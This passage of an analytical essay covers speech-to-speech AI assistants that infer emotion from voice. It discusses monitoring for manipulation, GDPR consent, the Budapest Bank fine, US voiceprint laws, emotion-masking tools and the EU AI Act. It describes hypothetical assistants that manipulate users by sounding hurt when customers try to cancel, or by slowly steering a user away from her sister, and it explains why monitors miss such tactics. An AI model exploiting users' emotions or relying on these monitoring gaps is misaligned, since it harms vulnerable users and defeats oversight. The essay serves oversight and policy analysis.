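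Models have done better at detecting manipulation in the written dialogues. In earlier work, GPT-4 Turbo judged about 72 percent of them correctly. But GPT-4 Turbo is a different and probably stronger model, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from speech. Chen and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and another audio model, but left them out of the main test because they labeled too many harmless recordings as manipulative. The study therefore found both errors that a live monitor needs to avoid, missed manipulation and false alarms.

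The human results are more worrying. Eight student volunteers judged 100 of the dialogues, half of them originally labeled manipulative. Their majority verdict matched the original label 72 percent of the time when they read the text and 56 percent of the time when they listened, which is not clearly better than chance.

The study shows that developers do not yet have a reliable set of examples for training or testing such a monitor, but it does not prove that people cannot hear manipulation. The original labels came from written dialogue, so they may be wrong about how a line sounds. The synthetic voices read each line separately and may not have sounded manipulative, and the recordings had no interruptions or overlapping speech. The dialogues were also between film characters, not between an assistant and a user.

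Part of the problem may be that "Is this speech manipulative?" is too broad a question. A monitor could instead check whether an assistant sounds disappointed when a user declines an offer. Speech emotion recognition is better suited to this than to identifying users' feelings, because its training labels record how a voice sounds to listeners, which is what the monitor needs to measure in the assistant's voice.

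### Manipulation that no single moment shows

A better classifier would still struggle with influence that builds up slowly. Suppose a user talks to an assistant every evening, often about her sister. The assistant murmurs encouragingly after 60 percent of her complaints and 50 percent of her plans to visit. Each murmur or silence is harmless by itself, but over a year the pattern may lead her to complain more and visit less.

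Neither a two-second window nor a whole call is long enough to show this pattern. A reviewer would need about 384 complaints and 384 plans for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the two rates. With four of each per call and one call an evening, that would take 96 calls, or more than three months. If the assistant treated other users the same way, a company could find the pattern in a single evening's calls from 100 people, but only if it knew what to compare and its records included the murmurs.

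Long conversations cause a related problem. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains that when a session has nearly filled the model's context, the system switches to a fresh copy of the model. The new copy receives the original instructions and a limited history made up of recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones. This keeps the call going, but a reviewer with only that history could not reconstruct how the assistant sounded an hour earlier.

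### Speech without written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it. If a model wrote "the customer sounds unsure, so I should make her feel guilty," a monitor could stop the answer before it began. The written reasoning sometimes omits what influenced the model, but it can reveal intentions that would not be apparent from a polite answer.

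Live speech leaves little time for safety monitoring. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to produce audio with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds with high reasoning. The extra reasoning raised its score on a test of spoken reasoning from 71.8 to 96.6 percent, but the longer delay was more than ten times the typical gap between speakers in human conversation.

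GPT-Live avoids the delay by delegating work to a background model. That model may reason in writing about the tax bill or the bank transfer, but the voice model decides when to sigh, pause or interrupt, and may not write down why. *An LLM Is All You Need* describes a full-duplex model whose internal text consists of the words to be spoken, fillers and control signals, so an investigator could read all of it without finding out why the model used a hurt tone.

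The background model's reasoning is unlikely to fill the gap. According to OpenAI's migration guide, delegating a task does not automatically send the call's audio to the model that handles it.

### Ways to improve monitoring

The most direct improvement is to monitor the audio itself. Developers who use GPT-Live can already do this, because OpenAI can send their servers a copy of the user's and the assistant's audio during the call. The copy of the assistant's speech can have gaps, and its timestamps do not show when the user heard each part, so a monitor could misjudge a pause. An audio monitor would still be much better than a transcript monitor at catching clear cases, such as an assistant laughing at someone who is crying. However, it would lag just as many words behind the speech and be no better at detecting patterns that develop slowly.

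Finding patterns that develop slowly requires reviewing whole sessions. OpenAI can store recordings with the user and the assistant on separate channels, which makes it easier to study moments when both are speaking. Developers have to turn on storage in advance, and the recordings are available for only 30 days, so anyone studying changes over several months would have to save copies or measurements along the way. Keeping intimate recordings for months also creates privacy risks.

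Stored calls also allow better experiments. Developers can start several new sessions from the same saved conversation, a feature that OpenAI offers for testing. An auditor could take a call up to the point where the customer is about to cancel, then continue it many times with the same words, spoken firmly in some sessions and hesitantly in others. If the assistant sounded hurt mainly in the hesitant sessions, it would be using the customer's hesitation. The auditor doesn't need a label for the customer's emotion or access to the inside of the model, but does need to suspect this behavior beforehand.

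A company could also log the emotions that its system infers. This is easy with explicit sensing, but with implicit sensing the company would have to run a separate emotion classifier and log its output. That log could be misleading, because the classifier might record "neutral" when the voice model reacted to a slight tremble in the user's voice, or "sad" when the voice model did not respond to the sadness.

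Measurements from inside the voice model would avoid this mismatch. Zhao and colleagues searched four open audio models for neurons that respond mainly to one emotion, then tested whether the models used those neurons. Switching off the neurons for one emotion reduced recognition of that emotion by an average of 7 to 18 percentage points more than switching off neurons for other emotions did. Amplifying the neurons selectively improved recognition. About 50 correctly recognized examples per emotion were enough to find the neurons in a given language.

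In principle, a developer could record the neurons that respond to a caller's sadness throughout a call and look for times when they became active just before a sales pitch. The same neurons might also be active just before the assistant offered comfort, so the developer could not identify manipulation from the recordings alone. A stronger test would repeat the call with those neurons switched off. If the assistant then stopped pressing the sad customer to stay, its earlier pressure probably depended on detecting the sadness.

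This is still a long way from a working monitor. Zhao and colleagues found the neurons while the models were answering multiple-choice questions about emotion, and the same neurons may not matter as much in ordinary conversation. The effects were weaker for fear, one of the emotions a bank or a crisis line would most want to track. Much of the signal was specific to one language or one set of recordings. Outside auditors also cannot examine a commercial model's neurons unless its developer gives them access.

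A simpler safeguard is to let the conversation continue at normal speed but delay the actions that follow from it. OpenAI advises developers to block sensitive actions until a check has passed, and to keep them blocked if the check fails or takes too long. A bank's assistant can keep chatting while a slower model examines the recording for signs of fear, as long as no money moves until that model has finished. A company could also give customers a week after the call to reverse any decision to stay subscribed, which would limit the damage if the assistant swayed them by sounding hurt and no monitor caught it.

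This protects people only when the harm results from an action that someone can delay or undo. It does not help a user who gradually stops calling her sister, because she has not asked the assistant to do anything.

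## Consent to having one's voice read for emotion

If an assistant's murmurs led a user to stop calling her sister, the company probably couldn't defend itself by saying that she had accepted the terms and kept talking. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be informed, specific, freely given, expressed through a clear action, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

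### Testing consent against a voice assistant

To give informed consent, people need to know what a company does with the sound of their voice. The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national privacy regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR, addressed this before speech-to-speech assistants existed. Its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) point out that a recording can reveal how stressed someone is, but a user can't tell whether anybody analyses it for stress. Companies therefore have to explain which aspects of the sound they process. A company that uses explicit sensing can write "we score your voice for anger", but one that uses implicit sensing can honestly write only that the way people speak may affect the answers they get. The user still won't know whether the assistant will respond to her hesitation by explaining more clearly or by pressing her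 harder to buy.

Consent also has to be specific, and the EDPB wants a separate opt-in for each purpose. A user might welcome a softer voice when she is upset but refuse to let the company use her mood for advertising or her recordings for training. The company can keep her recordings out of a training set, but it has much less control over what happens during a conversation, because the same numbers inside a speech-to-speech model could lead to either a gentle tone or a sales pitch. No setting separates the two, so the developer would have to train the model to use distress for one purpose and not the other, then test whether that worked.

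The hardest condition to meet is that people must be free to refuse. A customer can decline to give her date of birth, but she cannot speak without prosody, and even a deliberately flat voice is unusual enough to be a signal. Her real alternative is to type, which is a fair choice for most people who use ChatGPT at a desk but a poor one for someone who is blind or driving, or whose bank answers queries only by phone. The EDPB suggests that people with disabilities may benefit most from voice interfaces, but some of them are also the least able to refuse.

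Withdrawing consent doesn't undo every earlier use of a user's voice. Once she withdraws, the company can't train more models on her recordings and should delete them unless it has another lawful reason to keep them. According to the European Data Protection Board, the company does not have to delete a model it has already trained, though it should reduce the risk of personal information leaking from that model. If she withdraws during a call, a sob from five minutes earlier is already in the model's context. The company could end its influence by starting a new session with only a written summary that doesn't mention the sob.

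If a user's sister visits and they argue in the kitchen while the assistant is on, she has not consented to having her voice read for emotion. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says companies must inform everyone whose data an assistant processes, including people who set it off by accident, but concedes that this "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice".

To ignore every voice except its owner's, an assistant would normally have to compare each voice it hears with a stored *voiceprint*, a mathematical model of how one person sounds. The European Data Protection Board warns that this subjects bystanders to biometric processing without their knowledge. It recommends starting such recognition only when a user asks for it, perhaps after asking the people present. That could work for a single request, such as checking a bank balance, but a full-duplex assistant left on through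 dinner would have to ask again whenever someone walked in.

### When an emotional inference is protected

The GDPR lets companies process personal data without consent when this is necessary to perform a contract with the user, or when they have a *legitimate interest* that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The EDPB accepts a contract as a basis for processing needed to carry out a spoken request, but not for improving the service in general. It requires consent for building advertising profiles.

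The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says personalisation can be an intrinsic part of a service, depending on what the service is, what an average user expects, how the company promotes it and whether it could work without the personalisation. A company that advertises its assistant as empathetic therefore has a much stronger case for adapting to users' emotions without asking for consent than one that sells an assistant for setting kitchen timers.

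In a stricter part of the guidelines, the EDPB tells companies to keep data to a minimum by not analysing a voice for the speaker's mental state, possible illnesses or circumstances. In 2021 a company could comply by not adding an emotion classifier to its chain of models, but a speech-to-speech model has no separate emotion classifier to leave out.

The GDPR gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, which include health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A company can't process such data on the basis of a contract or legitimate interests alone, and explicit consent is usually the only exception a commercial assistant could use. Emotion is not on the list, so whether an inference about someone's emotion gets this protection depends on what it reveals and what the company does with it.

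| What the assistant does | Personal data? | Special category? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a logged-in user as irritated | Yes | Usually not |
| Matches her voice to a stored voiceprint | Yes | Yes, biometric |
| Infers from her voice that she may be depressed | Yes | Yes, health |
| Answers more gently, with no label | Yes, because it processes her voice | Unclear if the cue is a symptom |

The EDPB's guidelines say that the stricter rule, which requires explicit consent, applies when a company uses a voice to identify a person. The EDPB also calls voice data "inherently biometric", which people sometimes misread as meaning that all voice analysis needs explicit consent. An anger score attached to a known customer is ordinary personal data, even if it is wrong, because opinions and guesses about someone count as information about them.

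Classification as health data is the more likely route to stricter protection. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can belong to a special category even when it reveals sensitive information only indirectly. In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the buyer may not be the patient. By that reasoning, an uncertain inference that someone is depressed should also count. A single record that a user sounded sad probably would not, but recording sadness on forty evenings in a row comes close to recording a symptom.

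### Budapest Bank

The Hungarian data protection authority (NAIH) applied these rules to much simpler technology. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and a program analysed the new recordings each night. According to *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), an account of the case by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the program looked for keywords, silences and people talking over each other, and measured speed, volume and tone. It used these to guess how the customer had felt.

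The program then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to choose which customers to call back and ask what was wrong. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. It also analysed its staff's voices to measure their performance.

Customers had no realistic way to find out. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and preventing complaints but said nothing of substance about voice analysis. NAIH learned of the practice only while handling another matter. It opened an investigation in 2021, according to its own summary, which the EDPB published as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

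The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data. NAIH rejected this because each call had a unique number that led back to the customer, and employees could replay the recording. The bank also said that telling callers about the analysis would have made call introductions too long. It relied on a legitimate interest in keeping customers and working efficiently as its legal basis.

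Its impact assessment, the document in which a company must examine the risks of its own data processing, stated that no automated decisions were made. NAIH disagreed because the ranking influenced the employees who made the final choice. Lewis Silkin questions that conclusion because Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, covers those based "solely" on automated processing. NAIH's summary lists neither Article 22 nor Article 9, which covers special categories of data, among the provisions infringed. The absence of Article 9 fits the view that a guess about a caller's anger is usually ordinary personal data.

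NAIH did list serious infringements. The bank recognised that the analysis was high-risk but put no working safeguards in place. It gave customers no notice and no way to object, and it knew this when it planned the system. NAIH also treated keeping customers satisfied as a form of marketing, to which people have an unconditional right to object.

The software's inaccuracy also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* reports that NAIH found the software poor at predicting emotions and considered such analysis acceptable only in rare situations, such as treating certain patients. An intrusion is hard to justify if it doesn't achieve its purpose. The objection about accuracy will carry less weight as the software improves, but better software wouldn't fix the lack of notice.

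On February 8, 2022, NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and fined it 250 million forints, about €650,000. Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision. The fine was still Hungary's highest under the GDPR as of May 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026).

Lawyers differ on how far the decision reaches. Technology's Legal Edge reports that NAIH considered freely given and informed consent the only lawful basis for analysing emotions in a voice. According to CMS, using AI was not unlawful in itself, but the bank had not properly weighed its interests against its customers'. Under the first reading, a Hungarian company needs callers' consent to score their emotions, but under the second it might not if it weighs those interests properly.

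The bank's ranked list of its angriest customers also made NAIH's work easier. An assistant that responded to customers' anger during the call without scoring it would leave investigators no such list.

### California and Illinois

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Two state laws require written consent for some kinds of voice analysis, but only for narrow purposes.

California Penal Code section 637.3 targets voice-based lie detectors. It bars anyone in the state from using a system that examines voiceprints "or other voice stress patterns" to determine whether a person's statements are true, unless that person agreed in writing beforehand. Police officers are exempt. Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

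This rule would clearly cover an insurer's assistant that scored claimants for evasiveness, and saying "yes" at the start of the call would not count as written consent. It would not cover an assistant that softened its voice for a tearful customer. It is less clear whether the rule covers Hume AI's example of a customer who hesitantly confirms that she recognises a card payment. If the assistant asks another question because her "yes" sounded doubtful, it has arguably used her voice to judge whether her statement was true.

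Most recent suits under section 637.3 are about identity. Customers have sued financial companies, including Fidelity in 2022, for checking callers against stored voiceprints. They argue that this tests the truth of a caller's claim to be the account holder.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect a "voiceprint". People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, although a 2024 amendment limited how often one person can recover for repeated collection. The act does not mention emotion or define "voiceprint". It probably does not cover a program that detects sadness but cannot tell one speaker from another.

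The boundary is less clear in practice because emotion recognition and speaker recognition use many of the same measurements. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer alleged that an automated drive-through system analysed pitch, volume and other features of his voice to work out traits such as his age and accent. A federal judge let the case proceed, finding it reasonable to infer at that early stage that McDonald's had collected a voiceprint. The judge did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

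A voice assistant can pick up the voices of people who never agreed to use it, such as a user's sister in the kitchen. In a suit filed in December 2025, a woman alleged that Fireflies.AI, which makes an assistant that records and transcribes online meetings, had created a voiceprint of her in a meeting although she had never signed up for the service or agreed to its terms.

An assistant that adapts to emotion but doesn't judge truthfulness or identify speakers could probably comply with both statutes without asking for consent. Other state laws, such as those on recording calls, might still apply.

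### People read tone without asking

Some people conclude that a machine shouldn't need permission to read emotion in a user's voice, because nobody asks a friend for permission to notice that she has been crying. Tone is part of what a speaker communicates, and users of a conversational assistant may well expect it to matter. It would also be cruel to respond to a caller in despair by first presenting a consent form.

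The comparison with a human listener holds when an assistant responds to a feeling immediately, for the speaker's benefit, and keeps nothing afterwards. A bank clerk who hears fear in a customer's voice and delays a transfer has done what the customer would want. If an assistant did the same, a signed consent form would seem to add nothing.

The comparison with human listeners fails on memory and scale. A friend does not keep a searchable recording of every time someone cries, as a voice assistant could. A telephone salesman may exploit hesitation without asking permission, which weakens the claim that machines are unique here. But he learns only from his own calls and can only roughly describe his technique to colleagues, while the company in the cancellation example could detect a tiny effect across all its calls and use it on every caller the next morning.

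People can also hear emotion in each other's voices. A customer may hear that a salesman is embarrassed to press her, and he may stop because she sounds hurt. An assistant's voice gives her no such information about the company, because the developer or the business using the assistant can choose how it sounds.

It makes sense to worry less about permission to notice an emotion than about permission to store it, combine it with data from other calls or use it for somebody else's benefit. The distinction needs care, as the Budapest Bank case shows. A considerate clerk might call back an unhappy customer, but the bank did so by searching every call, ranking the callers and keeping the results.

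### Alternatives to a single click

A switch that turns off emotional adaptation would let people refuse it without giving up the service. Google's "affective dialog" setting was such a switch, but only developers could use it. Instructing a speech-to-speech model to disregard tone doesn't guarantee that it will. A reliable switch has to keep the sound of the voice from reaching the model, in effect by turning the assistant back into a cascaded system, which gives the model only a transcript. Replies would be slower, but many people might still choose that for a call to their insurer.

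Picard's idea of showing people what emotion a computer has read in them could be extended to a visible sign when emotion affects an answer. A speech-to-speech model has no emotion score to display, so it could do this only indirectly, by answering both the original audio and the same words in a flat synthetic voice, then comparing the answers.

Suppose a user says "everything is fine" in a shaky voice, and the assistant asks whether she is all right. It asks that question in 60 of 100 replays of the original recording, but in only 10 of 100 replays of a version with flat delivery. If the shaky voice only ever makes the question more likely, about 50 of the 60 questions, or five in six, are due to her delivery. "Your tone probably affected this answer" would be a fair notice. But no company will run 200 replays for every sentence, and changes in the assistant's own tone are harder to count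 than a question. The method suits spot checks and published averages better than live notices during a call. The EU AI Act requires some notice to people exposed to emotion recognition, but this user could not learn from a general notice which answer her voice had changed.

Processing speech on the user's own device can limit what the company collects. The European Data Protection Board already recommends creating and storing voiceprints only on the device. If the whole assistant ran on a phone, the company need not receive a user's sobs, and without receiving them it could not store them or sell advertising based on them. This can work with a speech-to-speech model if the model is small enough. It would not stop the assistant from influencing the user during the conversation, because a model on a phone can sound hurt at the right moment as well as one in a data centre can.

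Users could also try to disguise their emotions. *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion* (Testa, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for this called DARE-GP. A small device sits against a smart speaker, listens for the wake word and plays quiet tones while the user talks. The tones are meant to cover the frequencies that convey that household's emotions while still letting the smart speaker recognize the words.

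The researchers found the tones using *genetic programming*. A program generates many random combinations of tones and scores each on how well it fools a stand-in emotion classifier without spoiling the transcript. It then mixes and alters the best combinations over many generations. One finished set of tones works for a household's future commands, so the device doesn't need to calculate anything while someone is speaking.

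Testa and colleagues counted a success only when the masking made a previously correct classifier wrong about a recording and the transcript stayed correct. DARE-GP succeeded 67 to 85 percent of the time against six classifiers that were not used to choose the tones, but only 30 percent of the time against a seventh, built on the wav2vec model. When recorded speech was played to real Amazon Echo devices, the success rate was 71 to 82 percent, depending on distance, and Alexa got fewer than 2 percent of the words wrong. Filtering the sound to undo the masking helped the classifiers only slightly.

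The weak result on wav2vec matters most for current assistants because wav2vec learns its own features from raw audio, which is closer to how speech-to-speech models take in sound. The other classifiers used standard measurements of frequency. DARE-GP is also designed for cases where a company runs a separate emotion classifier and the user needs only an accurate transcript. A speech-to-speech model has no such classifier to fool, and the tones could change its answers in unintended ways. When the tones did fool wav2vec, about half of its wrong answers were "happy", so an assistant that made the same mistake might respond cheerfully to a crying user.

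The research appeared in a journal in 2023, and a patent document, *Privacy Against Acoustic Recognition of Emotion*, describes a device that makes the same kind of "emotionally obfuscating noise". *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (2025) examined ordinary audio-editing functions as a defence against emotion inference by large language models. *VoxGuard*, a study of hiding speakers' identities, found that simple attacks could recover gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymised voices. It did not test emotion, but a voice altered to defeat one emotion classifier may still be readable by another.

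Replacing a user's voice hides her emotion more reliably than adding noise does. Software on her phone could transcribe what she says and repeat it to the assistant in a flat synthetic voice. This would work with any speech-to-speech model because the model would never receive her original delivery. Her choice of words would still reveal some emotion. She would also need a quick way to turn the synthetic voice off, because a bank's assistant, for example, could not detect from it that she was frightened.

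## What the EU AI Act and other laws require

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies and distinguishes two roles. The *provider* develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it in a professional capacity. If a bank answers its phones with an assistant made by a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Companies outside the EU can also have duties if people in the EU use the system or its output.

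Three sets of rules matter most for emotion in the voice, and they start on different dates.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duty to inform people, Article 50(3) | Deployers | August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties, Annex III point 1(c) | Providers and deployers | December 2, 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

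The maximum fine for breaking a ban is the higher of two amounts for large companies and the lower of the two for small and medium-sized ones, according to Legiscope's *EU AI Act effective dates 2024-2027*. Authorities could not fine anyone for breaking the bans during the first six months, because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect on August 2, 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

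The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on July 8, 2026, postponed them to December 2027. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in technical standards, official guidance and the setting up of national authorities.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.

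The sound of a voice can be biometric data under the Act even if nobody uses it to identify the speaker. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a caller's anger score is usually ordinary personal data. Words alone are not biometric data under the Act. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) stresses that a system must work from biometric data to meet the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. A cascaded assistant that reads "I've been crying all day" in a transcript therefore falls outside that definition.

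The definition's distinction between voice and text makes more sense as a protection of privacy than as a safeguard against inaccuracy. People can choose their words more easily than they can control a tremble in their voice. But current models get more of their information about emotion from words than from tone, so the definition could cover a program that listens to calls for anger while excluding a more accurate one that analyses transcripts of the same calls.

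Recital 18, in the Act's preamble, lists examples of emotions, including anger, sadness, embarrassment and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes obvious expressions, such as a smile, a whisper or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion.

In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its reading of these terms in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile is not using emotion recognition. By the same logic, a phone system that detects a caller shouting and turns down the volume would not be recognising emotion, but it would be if it treated the shouting as a sign of anger.

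Under the draft, a company also can't avoid the rule by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Alan Cowen's preferred approach of predicting outcomes such as customer satisfaction would probably be covered too, because satisfaction is on the list in Recital 18. The definition also includes intentions, so it would cover the sensor in the cancellation example, which sorted hesitant callers from decided ones, even if nobody regarded hesitation as an emotion.

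Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission took comments on the draft guidelines until July 23 and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

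Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The assistant that sounded hurt when customers tried to cancel would probably meet every condition of the ban except the last. It changed thousands of decisions, but each person lost only the price of a subscription. The ban would be much more likely to cover an assistant that used the same voice to persuade a frightened customer to move her savings. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the Commission's examples of banned practices include manipulative designs that push users into substantial financial commitments.

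The Act may still apply to a developer whose model learned to sound hurt by accident, despite the word "purposefully". It covers techniques that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, and Recital 29 adds that the company need not have intended any harm. A company would have an especially weak excuse if it found the effect in its own call data and kept the voice.

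Recital 29 also covers harm that builds up over time, which could include the case of the woman whose assistant gradually led her to stop visiting her sister. Such harm would be hard to prove, because an investigator would need months of her calls and would have to show that the assistant's murmurs had caused the change.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, even without a manipulative technique. It covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and it has the same threshold of significant harm. A debtor sobbing because he has forty dollars left until Friday could qualify because of his finances, but a well-off person sobbing over a divorce probably could not. The list largely omits passing states such as grief, panic or doubt, which voice assistants are best placed to detect.

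Consumer law fills part of this gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars a trader from exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. It doesn't require significant harm, but the trader must be aware of the misfortune. A company that logs "distressed: 0.8" before making its sales pitch is clearly aware, but one whose model responds to a shaky voice without recording an emotion could argue that nobody there knew the customer was upset.

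### Emotion inference at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans marketing or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, whether or not it harms anyone. Recital 44 gives the reasons: doubts about the science, the intrusiveness of the technology, and the power that employers and schools have over workers and students.

*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists a call centre's use of voice recognition to track anger in its employees as an example of a prohibited practice. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission also applies the ban to recruitment and probation. According to the same report, staff may use such tools for their own training if the results don't reach the people responsible for personnel decisions.

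The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and Recital 44 mentions therapeutic use, but the Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. In its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, it said that they do not cover general monitoring of stress at work, and that a system for detecting burnout or depression among employees would remain illegal. A system that detects when a driver is falling asleep does not need an exception, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.

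The ban has one large gap because it covers only inferences from biometric data. An employer that cannot score its agents' voices for anger can still use software to look for anger in transcripts of their calls. That software would probably be high-risk under another part of Annex III, on monitoring workers, and the GDPR would apply too. But being wrongly marked as hostile would harm an agent just as much if the software judged his words rather than his tone.

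### The high-risk duties

Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission's draft gives several examples that involve voices. One is a call-centre system that analyses customers' pitch, volume and tone to measure satisfaction or pass angry callers to a human. Another is a system that listens to a concert crowd for signs of aggression. A third is a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate and suggests ways to feel better. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results.

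Providers can exempt some systems on the Annex III list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. Assigning a person an emotion score will usually count as profiling. In its July guidelines on a different article, the Commission described all emotion recognition systems as high-risk unless the Act bans them, which suggests it sees little room for exemptions.

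From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to assess and reduce risks, document how the system works, build in automatic logging, state the system's accuracy, and let people oversee and stop it. If a provider of an emotion recognition system has not fully followed official technical standards, an outside body will have to assess the system before it goes on sale.

These duties suit explicit sensing much better than implicit sensing, because only explicit sensing produces a score to log and test. A human supervisor could also do little to stop the assistant from speaking in a hurt tone, since even an automatic monitor may act only after the user has heard several words.

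The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market before December 2, 2027, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble of Regulation 2026/1744, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A company could therefore release an emotion-reading companion in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it did not change the design significantly. But few voice assistants stay the same for long. Google released two generations of its Gemini Live models between March and September 2026, and replacing the model would probably count as a significant change. It is less clear whether rewriting an assistant's instructions would count, even though that can change how it treats an upset caller.

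### The duty to tell people

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, explain that people must be notified no later than their first exposure to the system. The duty covers recordings analysed afterwards as well as live speech, so it would apply to a program like Budapest Bank's, which analysed customers' calls overnight. The duty also applies to older systems, with no grace period.

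The AI Act requires a deployer to disclose that an emotion recognition system is in use, but not to explain why or to report what the system inferred about anyone. A bank customer could hear "this call uses emotion recognition" and not know whether the bank wanted to protect her from fraud or sell her a loan.

In the Commission's example of an emotion notice, a pop-up appears before a computer game starts to inform players that the software is recording their faces to capture their emotions. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also uses a player's face as its example, but it allows deployers to give the notice by voice.

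The July guidelines discuss voice assistants under a different duty, in Article 50(1), which requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. For phone calls and voice assistants, the European Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A special tone or a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself. Reminders are likely to be necessary during longer conversations when users may be distressed or become attached to the assistant, as with AI companions.

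A deployer could combine the two notices in one sentence: "You are talking to an AI that analyses your voice for emotion." That would be clear, though it might do little to prevent emotional reliance.

The duty in Article 50(3) falls on deployers, and someone who talks to a companion for personal reasons is not a deployer. The company that runs the service probably is, because the July guidelines connect that role with responsibility for how a system is used, and one company can be both provider and deployer. It would then have to inform everyone exposed to the system, including a visiting sister. But if the assistant runs entirely on the user's phone, the company may have no continuing role in its use. Possibly nobody would then have to notify the sister, even though running the assistant on the phone is otherwise better for her privacy.

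### Five products under the Act

The table classifies five products that all take voice audio as input. The classification of the companion and the general assistant depends on how the provider presents these products.

| Product | Emotion recognition system? | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Voice companion that adapts its tone to the user's feelings | Probably | Notice required now, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
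| General assistant with implicit sensing and no stated emotional purpose | Unclear | Possibly no emotion rules, possibly the same as the companion |
| Phone bot that sends angry customers to a human | Yes | Notice required now, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| The same tool scoring the staff who take the calls | Yes | Banned |
| Tutor that a school uses to respond to frustration in pupils' voices | Yes | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons |

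Under the Commission's draft, AI companions are not high-risk in general, but some may be intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls. A companion advertised as detecting its user's feelings from their voice closely resembles the smartwatch described in the draft. One that offers sympathy based on a transcript does not meet the definition of an emotion recognition system, even if its voice is just as warm and its users become just as dependent.

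The phone bot matches the draft's call-centre example almost exactly. According to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, Article 5 allows a call centre to track customers' anger or impatience only if it does not track its employees' emotions at the same time. A careless company could break this rule when the bot transfers an angry customer to an employee. The line then carries both voices, and if the software keeps measuring anger on a mixed recording, it may start scoring the employee. The company should analyse only the customer's audio channel or switch the analysis off at the transfer.

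The school tutor is the modern version of Picard's piano teacher, a program that slowed down when a pupil sounded frustrated. Such a program is banned in schools, but a family could use it at home, where it would be classed as high-risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines draw the same distinction for a language-learning app with emotion recognition. People may use the app privately, but a school may not require its students to use it. The Bundesnetzagentur also lists monitoring students' attention as an example of a banned practice. A school's tutor can still slow down after three wrong answers, because wrong answers are not biometric data.

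### The assistant with no stated emotional purpose

A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini is the hardest case. Suppose its provider describes it as a helper for everyday tasks and never mentions emotion, but in tests it answers more gently when a user's voice shakes.

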